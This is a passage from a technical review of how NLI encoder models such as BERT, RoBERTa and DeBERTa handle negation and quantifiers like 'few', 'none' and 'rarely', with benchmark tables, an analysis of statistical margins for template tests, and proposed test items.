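More than half the pairs, 133 of them, involve quantities or frequencies, including all 16 with approximate negators. On this subset the best model's F1 was 0.486, against 0.629 on the whole set, and on contradictions it fell from 0.692 to 0.477. Truong and colleagues think that the model often fails to detect where a claim stops being true. From "Not one, not two, but three of them made the mistake", it correctly inferred that more than two did, but wrongly inferred that more than three did. This explanation is plausible for numbers, where the labels are clear, but across the whole subset the model's errors are hard to separate from the doubtful labels.

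### How often "few" causes errors

Cui and colleagues looked for errors in ordinary test data instead of writing new sentences. They sorted quantifiers into 11 types and wrote search patterns to find them in the hypotheses of SNLI, MultiNLI and ANLI, a harder dataset whose writers tried to fool existing models. About 10% of the hypotheses contained a quantifier. The researchers then fine-tuned the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa on several NLI datasets together and compared their accuracy, in percent, across the types:

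| Hypotheses with | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| "few" | 73.9 | 78.3 |
| "most" | 74.4 | 80.9 |
| "some" | 83.4 | 83.7 |
| "all" | 83.2 | 85.3 |
| any quantifier | 83.3 | 85.5 |
| All hypotheses | 84.4 | 87.3 |

Both models did worse on "few" and "most", which compare one part of a group with the rest, than on "some" and "all". But only 46 hypotheses contained "few", so each score on "few" has a standard error of more than six percentage points. The gaps of 9 to 11 points between accuracy on "few" and overall accuracy could be due to chance.

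The category also seems to mix two words. Cui and colleagues define "few A are B" as true when fewer A are B than are not:

|A ∩ B| < |A \ B|

"Few" here means less than half. This threshold is generous, since it would make "Few voters chose her" true of a candidate with 49% of the vote. The example given for the category is "Only a few teenagers were still listening to Rock 'n' Roll", which contains "a few", an expression that behaves very differently from "few". If the search pattern matched both expressions, a model's score on the category can't show how it handles "few" itself.

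To get harder examples, Cui and colleagues wrote GQNLI, a set of 300 hypotheses for 30 premises. They started with 100 pairs that a RoBERTa model labeled wrongly or with low confidence, and made the rest by swapping ordinary words, such as "dogs" for "cats". The hard examples tended to combine a quantifier with negation or with another quantifier. Two annotators agreed closely on the labels (0.895 after correcting for chance).

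RoBERTa's low scores are not very informative here, because the researchers chose the pairs to make it fail. The other models also did badly. The best, the base version of DeBERTaV3, scored 48%, and BERT scored 30%, slightly below the 33% expected from random guessing. "Few" occurs only nine times, probably in three sentences with three versions each because of the word-swapping. The models' accuracy on these nine ranges from 0% to 67%, but the results are too noisy to support any ranking.

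The swaps do make answers unstable, as professions did in the "but not" template. In one pair, the premise is that two thirds of a group of children wear red tops and the rest wear green, and the hypothesis is that 80% to 90% of them don't wear red. One DeBERTaV3 model correctly answered "contradiction", but got it wrong when the colours became beige and cyan.

### "None" against "some"

A simpler template separates the models much more clearly. Tarunesh and colleagues paired premises like "None of the wallpapers are green in colour" with hypotheses like "Some of the wallpapers are green in colour". The gold label, contradiction, doesn't depend on any threshold or on how the reader interprets "some". BERT and DistilBERT scored 0%, and RoBERTa scored 100%.

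BERT and DistilBERT scored 0%, which rules out guessing. The two sentences differ only in "none" and "some", so a model that measures word overlap would answer "entailment", but the published scores don't break down the wrong answers.

RoBERTa's 100% could also come from a shortcut, if it answers "contradiction" whenever the two quantifiers differ. It answered that way for "some" followed by "all". But Tarunesh and colleagues list only BERT and DistilBERT as failing when the premise has "all" and the hypothesis has "some", which is an entailment. So RoBERTa apparently can tell some of these combinations apart. It averaged 67% over the suite's 12 quantifier templates, against 45% for each of the others. Its larger size may account for part of the gap.

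This also qualifies the result on "but not". RoBERTa usually failed to use the negation in the premise in that test, but it always used "none" in this one. With "but not", the model has to connect the negation to the right one of two people, whereas "none" applies to the only group in the sentence.

### Reversed entailment in MED

*Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?* (Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Monotonicity Entailment Dataset (MED), a larger test of how words like "few" and "not" reverse entailment. MED is relevant to "rarely" because it tests the rule by which "rarely cycles" entails "rarely cycles fast". Monotonicity covers both upward entailing expressions, such as "some", and downward entailing ones, such as "not".

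MED has 5,382 pairs, according to *NeuralLog* (2021), which uses it to evaluate a system combining neural networks with logic. Of these pairs, 1,820 test upward inference, 3,270 test downward inference, and 292 involve neither. The pairs also cover conditionals, "and" and "or", and words such as "ever" that mostly appear in negative sentences.

The NLI models of 2019 scored under 55% and did especially badly on downward pairs. *Attentive Tree-structured Network for Monotonicity Reasoning* (2021), which presents a model designed to fix this weakness, reports that most models that do well on upward pairs do poorly on downward ones.

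The overall score depends heavily on the mix of pairs. A model that treated every downward pair as upward but got everything else right would score at most 39%, because downward pairs make up 61% of the dataset. The same model would score 66% if the two large groups swapped sizes. The separate scores for upward and downward pairs are therefore more useful than the total, both here and in any test of "rarely".

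### "Few" and the size of the model

Cognitive scientists James Michaelov and Benjamin Bergen tested "few" on language models that predict the next word, without asking for an NLI label. They gave more than 900 sentences to models including GPT-2, GPT-J and GPT-3 and examined how plausible the models rated different last words, such as "nuts" and "nails" after "few squirrels gather". *Bigger, Not Necessarily Better*, a Communications of the ACM article on tasks that get harder for larger models, describes the study.

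Squirrels do gather nuts, so "few" makes the first sentence false and the second one true. All the models had trouble predicting sensible last words after "few", and the larger ones did worse, a pattern called inverse scaling. Michaelov suspects that larger models learn the association between squirrels and nuts better, and that this association outweighs the quantifier. He doesn't think they get worse at "few" itself.

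Gupta (2023), in *Probing Quantifier Comprehension in Large Language Models*, attributed the earlier evidence of inverse scaling for "few" to an inappropriate testing method. When Gupta used other methods on models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, larger models were better at telling "few" from "most", although still not very good at it. Gupta found inverse scaling for "most" instead, which contradicts both the earlier work and experiments with people.

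The choice of comparison could change the conclusion. In an invented example, a model gives "nuts" a probability of 30% after "most squirrels gather" and 10% after "few squirrels gather", and gives "nails" 0.1% both times. The model fails if the test compares the two words after "few", because "nuts" is still more probable than "nails", but it passes if the test compares the two quantifiers, because "few" cuts the probability of "nuts" to a third. The second comparison isolates the effect of "few" better because it holds the association between squirrels and nuts constant.

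The disagreement is about models from 2023 or earlier. *GQG* (Wang and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2023), which appeared the same month as Gupta's reply, introduced a broader dataset of 18,360 prompts covering many quantifiers and used it to test open Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Studies from 2026 test current generative models on related questions about affixes and probability words.

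### Six items for testing "rarely"

None of these test sets has balanced, undisputed pairs with "rarely" itself. The six pairs below include two for each label, and the labels are correct for any "rarely" threshold that stays the same within a pair and is below the threshold for "often".

| Item | Premise | Hypothesis | Gold label | What a wrong answer would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana rarely cycles to work. | Ana often cycles to work. | Contradiction | Entailment: the model skips "rarely" or goes by word overlap. Neutral: it doesn't know that "rarely" rules out "often". |
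| 2 | Ana rarely cycles to work. | Ana does not often cycle to work. | Entailment | Contradiction: it reacts to "not" in the hypothesis or skips "rarely". Neutral: it doesn't connect "rarely" with "not often". |
| 3 | Ana rarely cycles to work. | Ana rarely cycles fast to work. | Entailment | Neutral: it doesn't reverse the direction of entailment. Contradiction: it reacts to "rarely" in the hypothesis. |
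| 4 | Ana rarely cycles fast to work. | Ana rarely cycles to work. | Neutral | Entailment: it doesn't reverse the direction, or goes by overlap. Contradiction: it reacts to "rarely" in the hypothesis. |
| 5 | Ana rarely, if ever, cycles to work. | Ana sometimes cycles to work. | Neutral | Contradiction: it treats "rarely" as "never". Entailment: it skips "rarely", or assumes "sometimes" in spite of "if ever". |
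| 6 | Ana often cycles to work. | Ana rarely cycles to work. | Contradiction | Entailment: it skips "rarely" in the hypothesis. Neutral: it doesn't know that "often" rules out "rarely". |

A model that ignores "rarely" but otherwise understands the sentences gets all six items wrong. One that answers "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains "not" or "rarely" gets items 1, 5 and 6 right, scoring 50%. One that treats "rarely" as "never" misses only item 5, scoring 83%. Most testers would consider that a pass, so item 5 needs its own score.

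Items 3 and 4 also need versions without "rarely". "Ana cycles to work" is neutral towards "Ana cycles fast to work", and the reverse pair is an entailment. If a model gets these plain versions right but items 3 and 4 wrong, its problem is with how "rarely" reverses the entailment. If it gets the plain versions wrong too, it may not understand how "fast" narrows the claim.

The test needs more than one name and one activity, because BERT's answers to the "but not" template depended heavily on the profession. The tester can replace cycling with about 20 other activities and "fast" with other details about manner, such as "slowly" or "alone". Details that change which occasions the sentence describes, such as "in the rain", would make item 3 neutral. Running the same items with "seldom" and "hardly ever" then shows whether the model has learned how approximate negators work or only how one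 of them works.

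## Comparing BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa

On ordinary MultiNLI data, DeBERTa performs best of the four encoders, followed by RoBERTa, BERT and DistilBERT. In the most direct test of negation, Tarunesh and colleagues ran all four on the same templates. The overall scores followed roughly the same order, but BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa scored about the same on negation. The negation average covers only seven templates, so it doesn't show that these three models handle negation equally well.

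### Averages over the whole suite

The table gives accuracy in percent. The last row is for a RoBERTa model of the same size, also trained on SNLI, the harder ANLI data and FEVER, a fact-checking dataset.

| Model | MultiNLI | Template suite | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 82.2 | 54.6 | 27.6 |
| BERT | 84.5 | 59.4 | 25.1 |
| RoBERTa | 90.2 | 68.2 | 22.0 |
| DeBERTa | about 91 | 69.9 | about 21 |
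| RoBERTa with more NLI data | 91.0 | 71.1 | 19.9 |

Every model loses about 20 points or more on the templates, even though their sentences are much simpler than MultiNLI's. Replacing RoBERTa with DeBERTa adds 1.7 points to the template score, and training RoBERTa on more varied NLI data adds 2.9.

These averages almost certainly describe the first version of the suite, which had 194 templates. Tarunesh and colleagues report the same five template averages, to the decimal, for LoNLI, which has 363 templates. Nearly doubling the suite is very unlikely to have left all five unchanged. The earlier paper also gives each model's accuracy on each of the 17 capabilities. Weighting those scores by the number of examples gives 59.4% for BERT, 54.5% for DistilBERT and 68.2% for RoBERTa, which matches the averages apart from rounding. The 69.9% reported for DeBERTa on LoNLI is therefore probably its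 score on the older suite.

### Negation and quantifiers

The averages by capability look quite different from the overall ranking. These percentages cover nine of the 17 capabilities in the first version, for the three models that Tarunesh and colleagues analysed in detail.

| Capability | Templates | BERT | DistilBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 7 | 67 | 69 | 67 |
| Quantifiers | 12 | 45 | 45 | 67 |
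| "And", "or" and "respectively" | 27 | 64 | 63 | 70 |
| Comparison | 22 | 64 | 49 | 68 |
| Numbers | 12 | 31 | 34 | 53 |
| Time | 24 | 47 | 41 | 61 |
| Space | 8 | 53 | 40 | 36 |
| Presupposition | 17 | 93 | 92 | 99 |
| Implicature | 19 | 30 | 16 | 35 |

RoBERTa beats BERT on 15 of the 17 capabilities. The exceptions are spatial reasoning, where RoBERTa is 17 points behind, and negation, where the two tie. Even DistilBERT, which has half as many layers as BERT, does no worse than the others on negation.

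All three models scored below 20% on "but not", one of the seven negation templates. Each model averaged between about 75% and 80% on the other six, so their scores are still close when "but not" is excluded.

The seven templates also leave out many of the suite's examples with "not". Tarunesh and colleagues classify the "respectively" templates as Boolean reasoning, so hypotheses like "Margaret is not from Russia", on which all three models scored 0%, don't affect the negation row. They also classify "Helen didn't hire all of the teachers" as implicature. A model could score 100% on negation and still fail all of these templates. With Microsoft's *LoNLI v1.0*, the public release of the larger suite, a researcher could compute a more meaningful average over every template with a negation cue in either sentence, whatever its capability.

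RoBERTa leads on quantifiers by 22 points over 12 templates, equivalent to getting between two and three more templates entirely right. Eight of those points come from the template that pairs "none" with "some", on which RoBERTa scored 100% and the other two models scored 0%.

Tarunesh and colleagues report that DeBERTa does only slightly better than RoBERTa across the capabilities they tested, and still struggles with space, numbers, world knowledge and implicature.

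### How much seven templates can show

The seven negation templates produced 7,000 examples. If these were independent, the standard error of a 67% score would be √(0.67 × 0.33 / 7,000), or 0.56 percentage points, and the 95% margin would be 1.96 times that, about ±1 point. DistilBERT's 69% would then be a real improvement on BERT's 67%.

But examples from one template are nearly identical, and a model often gets almost all of them right or almost all of them wrong. If each template were wholly right or wholly wrong, there would be only seven independent results. The standard error would then be √(0.67 × 0.33 / 7), or 17.8 points, and the margin would be about ±35. This approximation is crude with so few results, but it means that a score of 67% is weak evidence of how the model would do on seven other negation templates.

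Both calculations are special cases of the standard formula for data that come in groups. With *k* templates, *m* examples in each and an average accuracy *p*,

variance = *p*(1 − *p*) / (*km*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

where ρ measures how alike the results within a template are, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). A small ρ is enough to do most of the damage. At ρ = 0.1, the margin for the seven templates is already about ±11 points.

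The true value is probably much higher than 0.1. RoBERTa scored below 20% or above 80% on 166 of the 194 templates, DistilBERT on 142 and BERT on 136. So the true margin is closer to ±35 points than to ±1, especially for RoBERTa.

Comparing two models template by template controls for the difficulty of each template, because both models are tested on the same ones. The simplest method is to count how many templates each model wins. If the models were equally good, each would win any given template half the time, and the probability that either one would win six out of six is 2 × (1/2)<sup>6</sup>, or 3.1%. For five out of five, the probability is 6.3%, just above the usual 5% threshold. With seven templates, one model therefore has to win at least six and lose none for the difference to be statistically significant.

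DeBERTa scores 63 points higher than RoBERTa on the "but not" template. If the two models had tied on six other negation templates, DeBERTa's average would be 9 points higher, but the standard error of that average difference, calculated from the seven differences, would also be 9 points. An advantage that comes from one template could easily disappear with a different choice of templates.

The gap between DeBERTa and RoBERTa on the whole suite is similarly fragile. It is 1.7 points, or about three templates out of 194.

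### Family and size

Tarunesh and colleagues tested base-size BERT and DistilBERT against large RoBERTa and DeBERTa. Because the models differed in size as well as design, this comparison couldn't show which design handles negation best, even with hundreds of negation templates.

The fine-tuning differed too. They downloaded RoBERTa and DeBERTa already fine-tuned on MultiNLI, but fine-tuned BERT and DistilBERT themselves with three passes through the data. Their BERT and DistilBERT also convert all text to lower case, while RoBERTa keeps capital letters. This difference could matter in templates full of names.

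Model size alone can change scores on template tests by 10 points or more, though the evidence here comes from recognising duplicate questions, not NLI. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the base and large versions of RoBERTa and DeBERTaV3 on that task and gave them 53 tests made with the CheckList method. The large RoBERTa beat the base version by at least 10 points on 15 tests, and the large DeBERTaV3 did so on 11. In each family, the large model scored at least 10 points lower than the base model on only one test.

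*Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* includes the comparison missing from the template study. Rezaei and Blanco tested both sizes of BERT and RoBERTa on the pairs in which Hossain and colleagues had negated the main verb. Their main interest was a new training method, but they also report results for all four models without it, and the table gives these accuracies in percent.

| Test pairs | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
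|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, original | 84.5 | 86.2 | 87.8 | 90.6 |
| MultiNLI, verb negated | 63.5 | 67.5 | 67.1 | 69.9 |
| SNLI, original | 89.9 | 91.6 | 92.1 | 93.1 |
| SNLI, verb negated | 44.8 | 50.0 | 55.2 | 56.0 |
| RTE, original | 64.6 | 67.5 | 70.8 | 83.4 |
| RTE, verb negated | 52.7 | 53.4 | 58.7 | 84.7 |

On the original MultiNLI pairs, RoBERTa-large scores 6.1 points higher than BERT-base. Going from base to large adds 1.7 points for BERT and 2.8 for RoBERTa, while going from BERT to RoBERTa adds 3.3 points at the base size and 4.4 at the large size. Model family therefore matters more than size, and RoBERTa-base beats BERT-large with little more than a third of its parameters. Other families gain about as much from size. Dikaios and colleagues, for example, list 88.8% for DeBERTa-base and 91.1% for DeBERTa-large, which puts DeBERTa within about a point of RoBERTa at equal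 size.

On the negated MultiNLI pairs, the gap between BERT-base and RoBERTa-large is almost the same, at 6.4 points, but model size now matters as much as model family. BERT-large and RoBERTa-base have nearly equal scores. The 1,500 negated pairs were made from 500 originals, so each score has a margin of error between ±2.4 and ±4.1 points, depending on how similar the three versions of each original are. These margins are small enough to distinguish BERT-base from RoBERTa-large, but not models with neighbouring scores.

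Scores drop by similar amounts from the original MultiNLI pairs to the negated ones: 21.0 points for BERT-base, 18.7 for BERT-large and 20.7 for both sizes of RoBERTa. RoBERTa's higher score on negated pairs therefore seems to come from being better at MultiNLI in general, since its score would drop less if it were especially good at "not". This fits the tie on the seven negation templates reasonably well, although seven templates are too few to confirm it.

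On SNLI, by contrast, moving from BERT-base to RoBERTa-base adds 10.4 points on the negated pairs, while moving from RoBERTa-base to RoBERTa-large adds only 0.8. Even RoBERTa-large scores 56.0%, no better than the 56.5% from always answering "neutral".

### Which sentence contains the "not"

Rezaei and Blanco also break the scores down by which sentence contains the added negation. Each figure here is the percentage accuracy on 500 pairs.

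| Model | SNLI: premise | SNLI: hypothesis | SNLI: both | MultiNLI: premise | MultiNLI: hypothesis | MultiNLI: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 32.6 | 58.8 | 41.8 | 62.0 | 65.6 | 63.0 |
| BERT-large | 41.2 | 62.2 | 46.6 | 65.2 | 71.6 | 65.8 |
| RoBERTa-base | 49.2 | 68.6 | 47.8 | 65.4 | 71.0 | 65.0 |
| RoBERTa-large | 51.4 | 69.4 | 47.2 | 70.0 | 73.2 | 66.4 |

Most of RoBERTa's advantage on SNLI comes from negated premises, where RoBERTa-base beats BERT-base by 16.6 points. BERT-base gets 32.6% of these pairs right, about the same as random guessing. Fine-tuning on SNLI's captions can't teach a model much about negated premises, so RoBERTa presumably does better because of its more extensive pre-training.

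When both sentences contained "not", the choice of model mattered least. On SNLI, BERT-large and both sizes of RoBERTa scored between 46.6% and 47.8%, and on MultiNLI all four models were within 3.4 points of each other. These pairs require a model to combine two negations, and neither more parameters nor more pre-training text helped much.

RTE has only two labels, entailment and not entailment. When only the hypothesis contains "not", BERT-base scores 40.2%, BERT-large 40.8%, RoBERTa-base 53.6% and RoBERTa-large 87.6%. Negating the hypothesis usually removes an entailment, so scores near 40% suggest that BERT often kept predicting "entailment" because the words still matched. RoBERTa-large evidently mostly avoided this error, but it has no such advantage on SNLI or MultiNLI, so the RTE scores don't show that a model needs to be large and well trained to handle "not".

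Repeated measurements also agree least on RTE. In Hossain and colleagues' original study, BERT scored 57.6% on the negated RTE pairs, while Rezaei and Blanco's BERT-base scored 52.7%. On the negated SNLI pairs, Hossain and colleagues' RoBERTa scored 51.9% and Rezaei and Blanco's RoBERTa-base scored 55.2%. Both studies apparently used the base versions, since their scores on the original MultiNLI pairs are nearly identical. So fine-tuning the same model again can change its score by 3 to 5 points, which is as large as many of the differences between models. Because scores varied so much between runs, Gupta and colleagues tuned the learning rate for every model and averaged three runs for all but the very largest.

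### Scoring both members of a pair together

Averages also hide whether a model is right about a sentence and its negation at the same time. Suppose it gets a share *p*<sub>1</sub> of the affirmative items right and a share *p*<sub>2</sub> of the negated ones. The share of pairs with both items right can be anywhere between these limits:

max(0, *p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub> − 1) and min(*p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub>)

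If both scores are 50%, the pair score could be anywhere from 0% to 50%. It is 0% for a model that gives the same answer to both items when the right answers differ. The pair score can't be calculated from the published averages, so the tester has to record it directly.

The best data on this come from CondaQA, a question-answering test that Rezaei and Blanco used as their main benchmark. Crowd workers took Wikipedia passages that contain a negation and rewrote each one in three ways. One rewrite keeps the meaning, one changes what the negation applies to, and one undoes the negation. In a simplified example, undoing the negation turns "He didn't go to the store, but he went to the park" into "He went to the store and the park." The model answers the same question about each version.

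The table shows the untreated models' scores, in percent, on the original passages and on the versions without the negation. The last column is the product of the two separate scores, which would equal the pair score if a model's success on one version were unrelated to its success on the other.

| Model | Original right | Negation undone, right | Both right | Both right if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
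| BERT-base | 44.8 | 47.3 | 14.1 | 21 |
| BERT-large | 49.4 | 47.8 | 13.6 | 24 |
| RoBERTa-base | 50.1 | 44.1 | 11.1 | 22 |
| RoBERTa-large | 66.6 | 65.6 | 45.8 | 44 |

Three of the models answer close to half the questions correctly on each version, but they get both versions right only 11% to 14% of the time, well below the rate expected if their answers to the two versions were independent. This is probably because they often give the same answer with or without the negation, so being right on one version makes them wrong on the other. RoBERTa-base gets both versions right 48.4% of the time when the second only paraphrases the first, so its difficulty is specific to changes in meaning.

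The pair score also changes the ranking. RoBERTa-base is ahead of BERT-base on accuracy over all versions (48.2% against 45.4%) but behind it on pairs that differ in the negation. RoBERTa-large is far ahead on both measures, so size makes a big difference within the RoBERTa family here, unlike on SNLI.

That last result needs some caution because the baseline scores differ between studies. The CondaQA paper reported 54.1% for RoBERTa-large, while Rezaei and Blanco measured 64.9% for the same untreated model. The share of question groups with every version right was 13.6% in the earlier study and 29.6% in the later one. The difference must come from the fine-tuning or another part of the set-up. Anyone comparing a new model with a published baseline should fine-tune the baseline again under the same conditions.

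Pair scores take little extra work when the items come from templates, because a program can generate both items in a pair with the same names and professions. Writing pairs by hand for an existing dataset is slower, but Gupta and colleagues cite earlier work in which an expert could write about 1,000 such examples in a week.

A sensible comparison of these four encoders would use the base and large versions of each family, several fine-tuning runs of each, and a few dozen negation templates with a matching affirmative version of every item, and would report the pair score for each template. No published study has done all of this.

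### Newer encoders and current uses

Most published results on negation for DeBERTaV3, the later version of DeBERTa, are poor. After standard NLI training by She and colleagues, the base model scored 5% on the ScoNe examples where a single "not" reverses the entailment. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned and stress-tested 19 models, including two sizes of DeBERTaV3, but they report only the best score among the models that reached 85% on ordinary data. That score is an upper limit for DeBERTaV3 if it was one of those models.

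| Test | Best accuracy among those models (%) |
|---|---|
| MultiNLI, matched half | 90.6 |
| The same, with "and true is true" added to the hypothesis | 83.1 |
| The same, with "and false is not true" added | 76.8 |
| Diagnostic set: double negation | 94.1 |
| Diagnostic set: negative prefixes and suffixes | 91.0 |
| Diagnostic set: negation | 76.8 |
| Diagnostic set: upward entailing | 79.4 |
| Diagnostic set: downward entailing | 30.0 |

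When Aspillaga and colleagues ran the same test on BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa in 2020, the best score with "and false is not true" was 60.0%, so 76.8% is a clear improvement. More than half of the remaining loss comes from adding any empty clause, though the best scores in the two rows may belong to different models. No model that reached 85% on ordinary data scored above the 30.0% in the last row, which is the most important result for "rarely" because "rarely" is downward entailing.

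ModernBERT (2024) is a more recent alternative. According to *skLEP* (2025), a benchmark for Slovak that also describes English models, it has versions with 149 million and 395 million parameters and can read texts of up to 8,192 word pieces. Its developers trained it on 2 trillion word pieces of mostly English text. *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?* (2025) examines how much architecture and training data each affect the performance of such encoders, the same problem that complicates the comparison of BERT with RoBERTa. None of the negation studies described so far includes ModernBERT, so it would be a natural addition.

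Negation researchers still mostly use the older models. Gupta and colleagues mention a 2022 complaint that BERT-base remained the usual baseline even though larger and better models would fit on a single graphics processor. In September 2026, Tan and Blanco again chose BERT-large and RoBERTa-large for *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, alongside small generative models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Using the same baselines makes results easier to compare over time, but it leaves a gap in the evidence about the encoders people deploy.

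One deployed encoder is a DeBERTaV3-large model fine-tuned on NLI and topic-classification data. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* uses it to classify medical abstracts, partly because this avoids the regulatory problems of training on patient data. In this method, the document being classified is the premise, so any "not" or "rarely" is usually in the premise. On both SNLI and MultiNLI, BERT and RoBERTa did worse when "not" was added to the premise than when it was added to the hypothesis, by up to 26 points. A test for this use should therefore put most of its negations in the premise, as in "The patients did not have heart disease."

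## Finding out why a model misses or invents a contradiction

Encoders make opposite mistakes with negation. They label "Katherine and Daniel are from Libya and India respectively" and "Katherine is not from India" a contradiction, although the first sentence entails the second. But most of them miss the contradiction between "Frances but not Jerry is a designer" and "Jerry is a designer". Researchers have proposed four explanations. Encoders may have learned that negative words signal contradiction, or that shared words signal entailment. Their training data may have let them ignore negation, or pre-training may never have taught them what it means. These explanations predict different errors, so researchers can test them against each other.

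### Negative words as a sign of contradiction

The crowd workers who built SNLI and MultiNLI had to write a false sentence for every premise, and adding a negative word is a quick way to do it. For an SNLI premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock, the contradicting hypothesis is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "annotation artifacts" for the patterns these habits leave, which a model can use to predict the label without any reasoning.

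They measured the effect by training a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premises, it couldn't do inference. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) reports the same kind of test with a neural network. The table gives accuracy in percent. Always giving the most common label would score about 35%.

| Data | Gururangan and colleagues | Poliak and colleagues |
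|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 67.0 | 69.0 |
| MultiNLI, matched | 53.9 | 55.5 |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 52.3 | 55.2 |

Poliak and colleagues then looked for the words that give the label away. For each word *w* and label *l*, they computed the share of the hypotheses containing the word that carry the label:

p(*l* | *w*) = count(*w*, *l*) / count(*w*)

In SNLI, "Nobody" occurred 52 times, always in a contradiction. Contradictions also made up 93% of the hypotheses with "empty", 90% of those with "alone" and 84% of those with "no". The figure for "sleeping" was 88%, because workers could write a contradiction by saying that someone was asleep and so couldn't be doing whatever the photo showed.

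"Not" isn't among the ten contradiction words that Poliak and colleagues list. Gururangan and colleagues name "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" as strong indicators of contradiction, but note that even the most telling words are not very frequent. So the evidence that "not" itself signals contradiction is weaker than people often assume. In MultiNLI, 48% of negated pairs are contradictions, so negation suggests a contradiction but doesn't reliably predict one.

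A small bias towards contradiction could still be enough to produce the extreme scores on templates. A classifier outputs its most probable label, so the bias decides the answer when the rest of the sentence pair gives no clear evidence. All the examples from one template are subject to a similar bias, which would explain why a model can be wrong on 1,000 out of 1,000.

To see how much full NLI models depend on such cues, Gururangan and colleagues split the test data into pairs the hypothesis-only classifier got right ("easy") and pairs it got wrong ("hard"). The best of their three models, all from before BERT, scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. On matched MultiNLI it scored 87.6% and 64.1%. They conclude that models rely heavily on artifacts. That is probably right, though some easy pairs are easy for legitimate reasons (an "animal" hypothesis often follows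 from a premise about a dog), and 72.7% is still far above guessing.

This explanation fits the invented contradictions in the "respectively" templates and the errors caused by "nobody" at the start of a hypothesis. It doesn't fit "but not", where the hypothesis has no negative word. It also doesn't fit the stress test that appends "and false is not true", because the extra errors that Naik and colleagues found were false neutrals. *Improving Robustness by Augmenting Training Sentences with Predicate-Argument Structures* (Moosavi, de Boer and colleagues, 2020) still describes that test as a check on whether "not" pushes a model towards contradiction.

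### Shared words as a sign of entailment

Workers often wrote entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of SNLI's entailed hypotheses use only words from their premise, against 0.2% of the neutral and contradicted ones. Since the labels are balanced, such a hypothesis is an entailment about 96% of the time, so complete overlap is as strong a clue as "no" or "empty".

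McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to check whether models use this clue. It covers three shortcuts, each a special case of the one before. The shortcuts are to predict entailment whenever the hypothesis is made of the premise's words, whenever it is an unbroken stretch of the premise, and whenever it is a complete clause or phrase in the premise. Each shortcut has 5,000 template-generated examples where it gives the right answer and 5,000 where it doesn't. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so guessing scores 50%. The last two columns give the accuracy of a BERT-base model that scored 84% on MultiNLI.

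| Shortcut | Pair on which it fails | Shortcut right | Shortcut wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same words | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. | 95% | 16% |
| Unbroken stretch | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. | 99% | 4% |
| Complete clause | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. | 98% | 16% |

Crowd workers also found HANS hard, scoring 76%, though three linguists averaged 97%. The crowd workers did about equally well whichever answer was right, whereas nearly all of BERT's errors are wrong predictions of entailment.

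"Jerry is a designer" is an unbroken stretch of "Frances but not Jerry is a designer", just as "The actor danced" is in the HANS pair. BERT scored 6% on the HANS template with that structure and 22.5% on the "but not" template. The overlap explanation therefore predicts the "but not" failure, and it also predicts that the wrong answers are entailments. The accuracy scores alone can't confirm the second prediction.

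McCoy and colleagues searched MultiNLI's training set and found 2,158 pairs that support the same-words shortcut and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis doesn't, as in "I don't care" and "I care". They suggest that a model could get these right with another shortcut, answering "contradiction" whenever only the premise is negated. But a model that had learned this shortcut would get "but not" right every time, and BERT doesn't. Either BERT didn't learn it, or it learned it only for a "not" attached to the main verb.

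The pairs McCoy and colleagues counted make up only 0.6% of the training set, so BERT probably learned from partial overlap as well. Moosavi and colleagues report that a model using only overlap features gets 65% accuracy on MultiNLI, more than the hypothesis-only classifiers.

Some of the preference may not come from NLI data. Moosavi and colleagues also fine-tuned encoders on SWAG, where the task is to choose the most plausible next sentence out of four. A model that uses only overlap scores 26% there, about the same as guessing. When they replaced one wrong ending with a sentence that closely copied the premise but made a mistake, such as swapping subject and object, the encoders' accuracy fell below random guessing.

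Word overlap also explains the false neutrals after "and false is not true", as Naik and colleagues argued. But it can't explain why models reject "Katherine is not from India", a hypothesis that takes nearly all its words from the premise. In that case, "not" affects the prediction more than the overlap does.

### How often negation matters in the training data

Training does little to teach a model about "not" if the word rarely affects the labels. Hossain and colleagues used a program to detect negation cues in several large collections of English, and found negation in 8.7% (Wikipedia) to 29.9% (written conversations) of sentences. In the NLI data, it appears in 1.19% of SNLI's sentences and 22.63% of MultiNLI's.

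They then read 100 negated pairs from each dataset and judged whether deleting the negation would change the label. It would not in 48% of the SNLI pairs and 52% of the MultiNLI pairs. The total hides big differences between labels:

| Gold label | Unimportant negations, SNLI | Unimportant negations, MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 38% | 78% |
| Neutral | 93% | 83% |
| Contradiction | 24% | 24% |
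| All | 48% | 52% |

These figures give a rough estimate of how many pairs a model would get wrong by ignoring negation. In SNLI, 1.19% of sentences contain a negation, which is at most 2.4% of pairs. About half of those negations matter, so the model would get around one pair in a hundred wrong, and the explanation that training rewards ignoring negation is convincing. In MultiNLI, 31% of the development pairs contain a negation, so the same calculation gives about 15 pairs in a hundred. Training would correct errors that frequent, so the explanation is an overstatement for MultiNLI.

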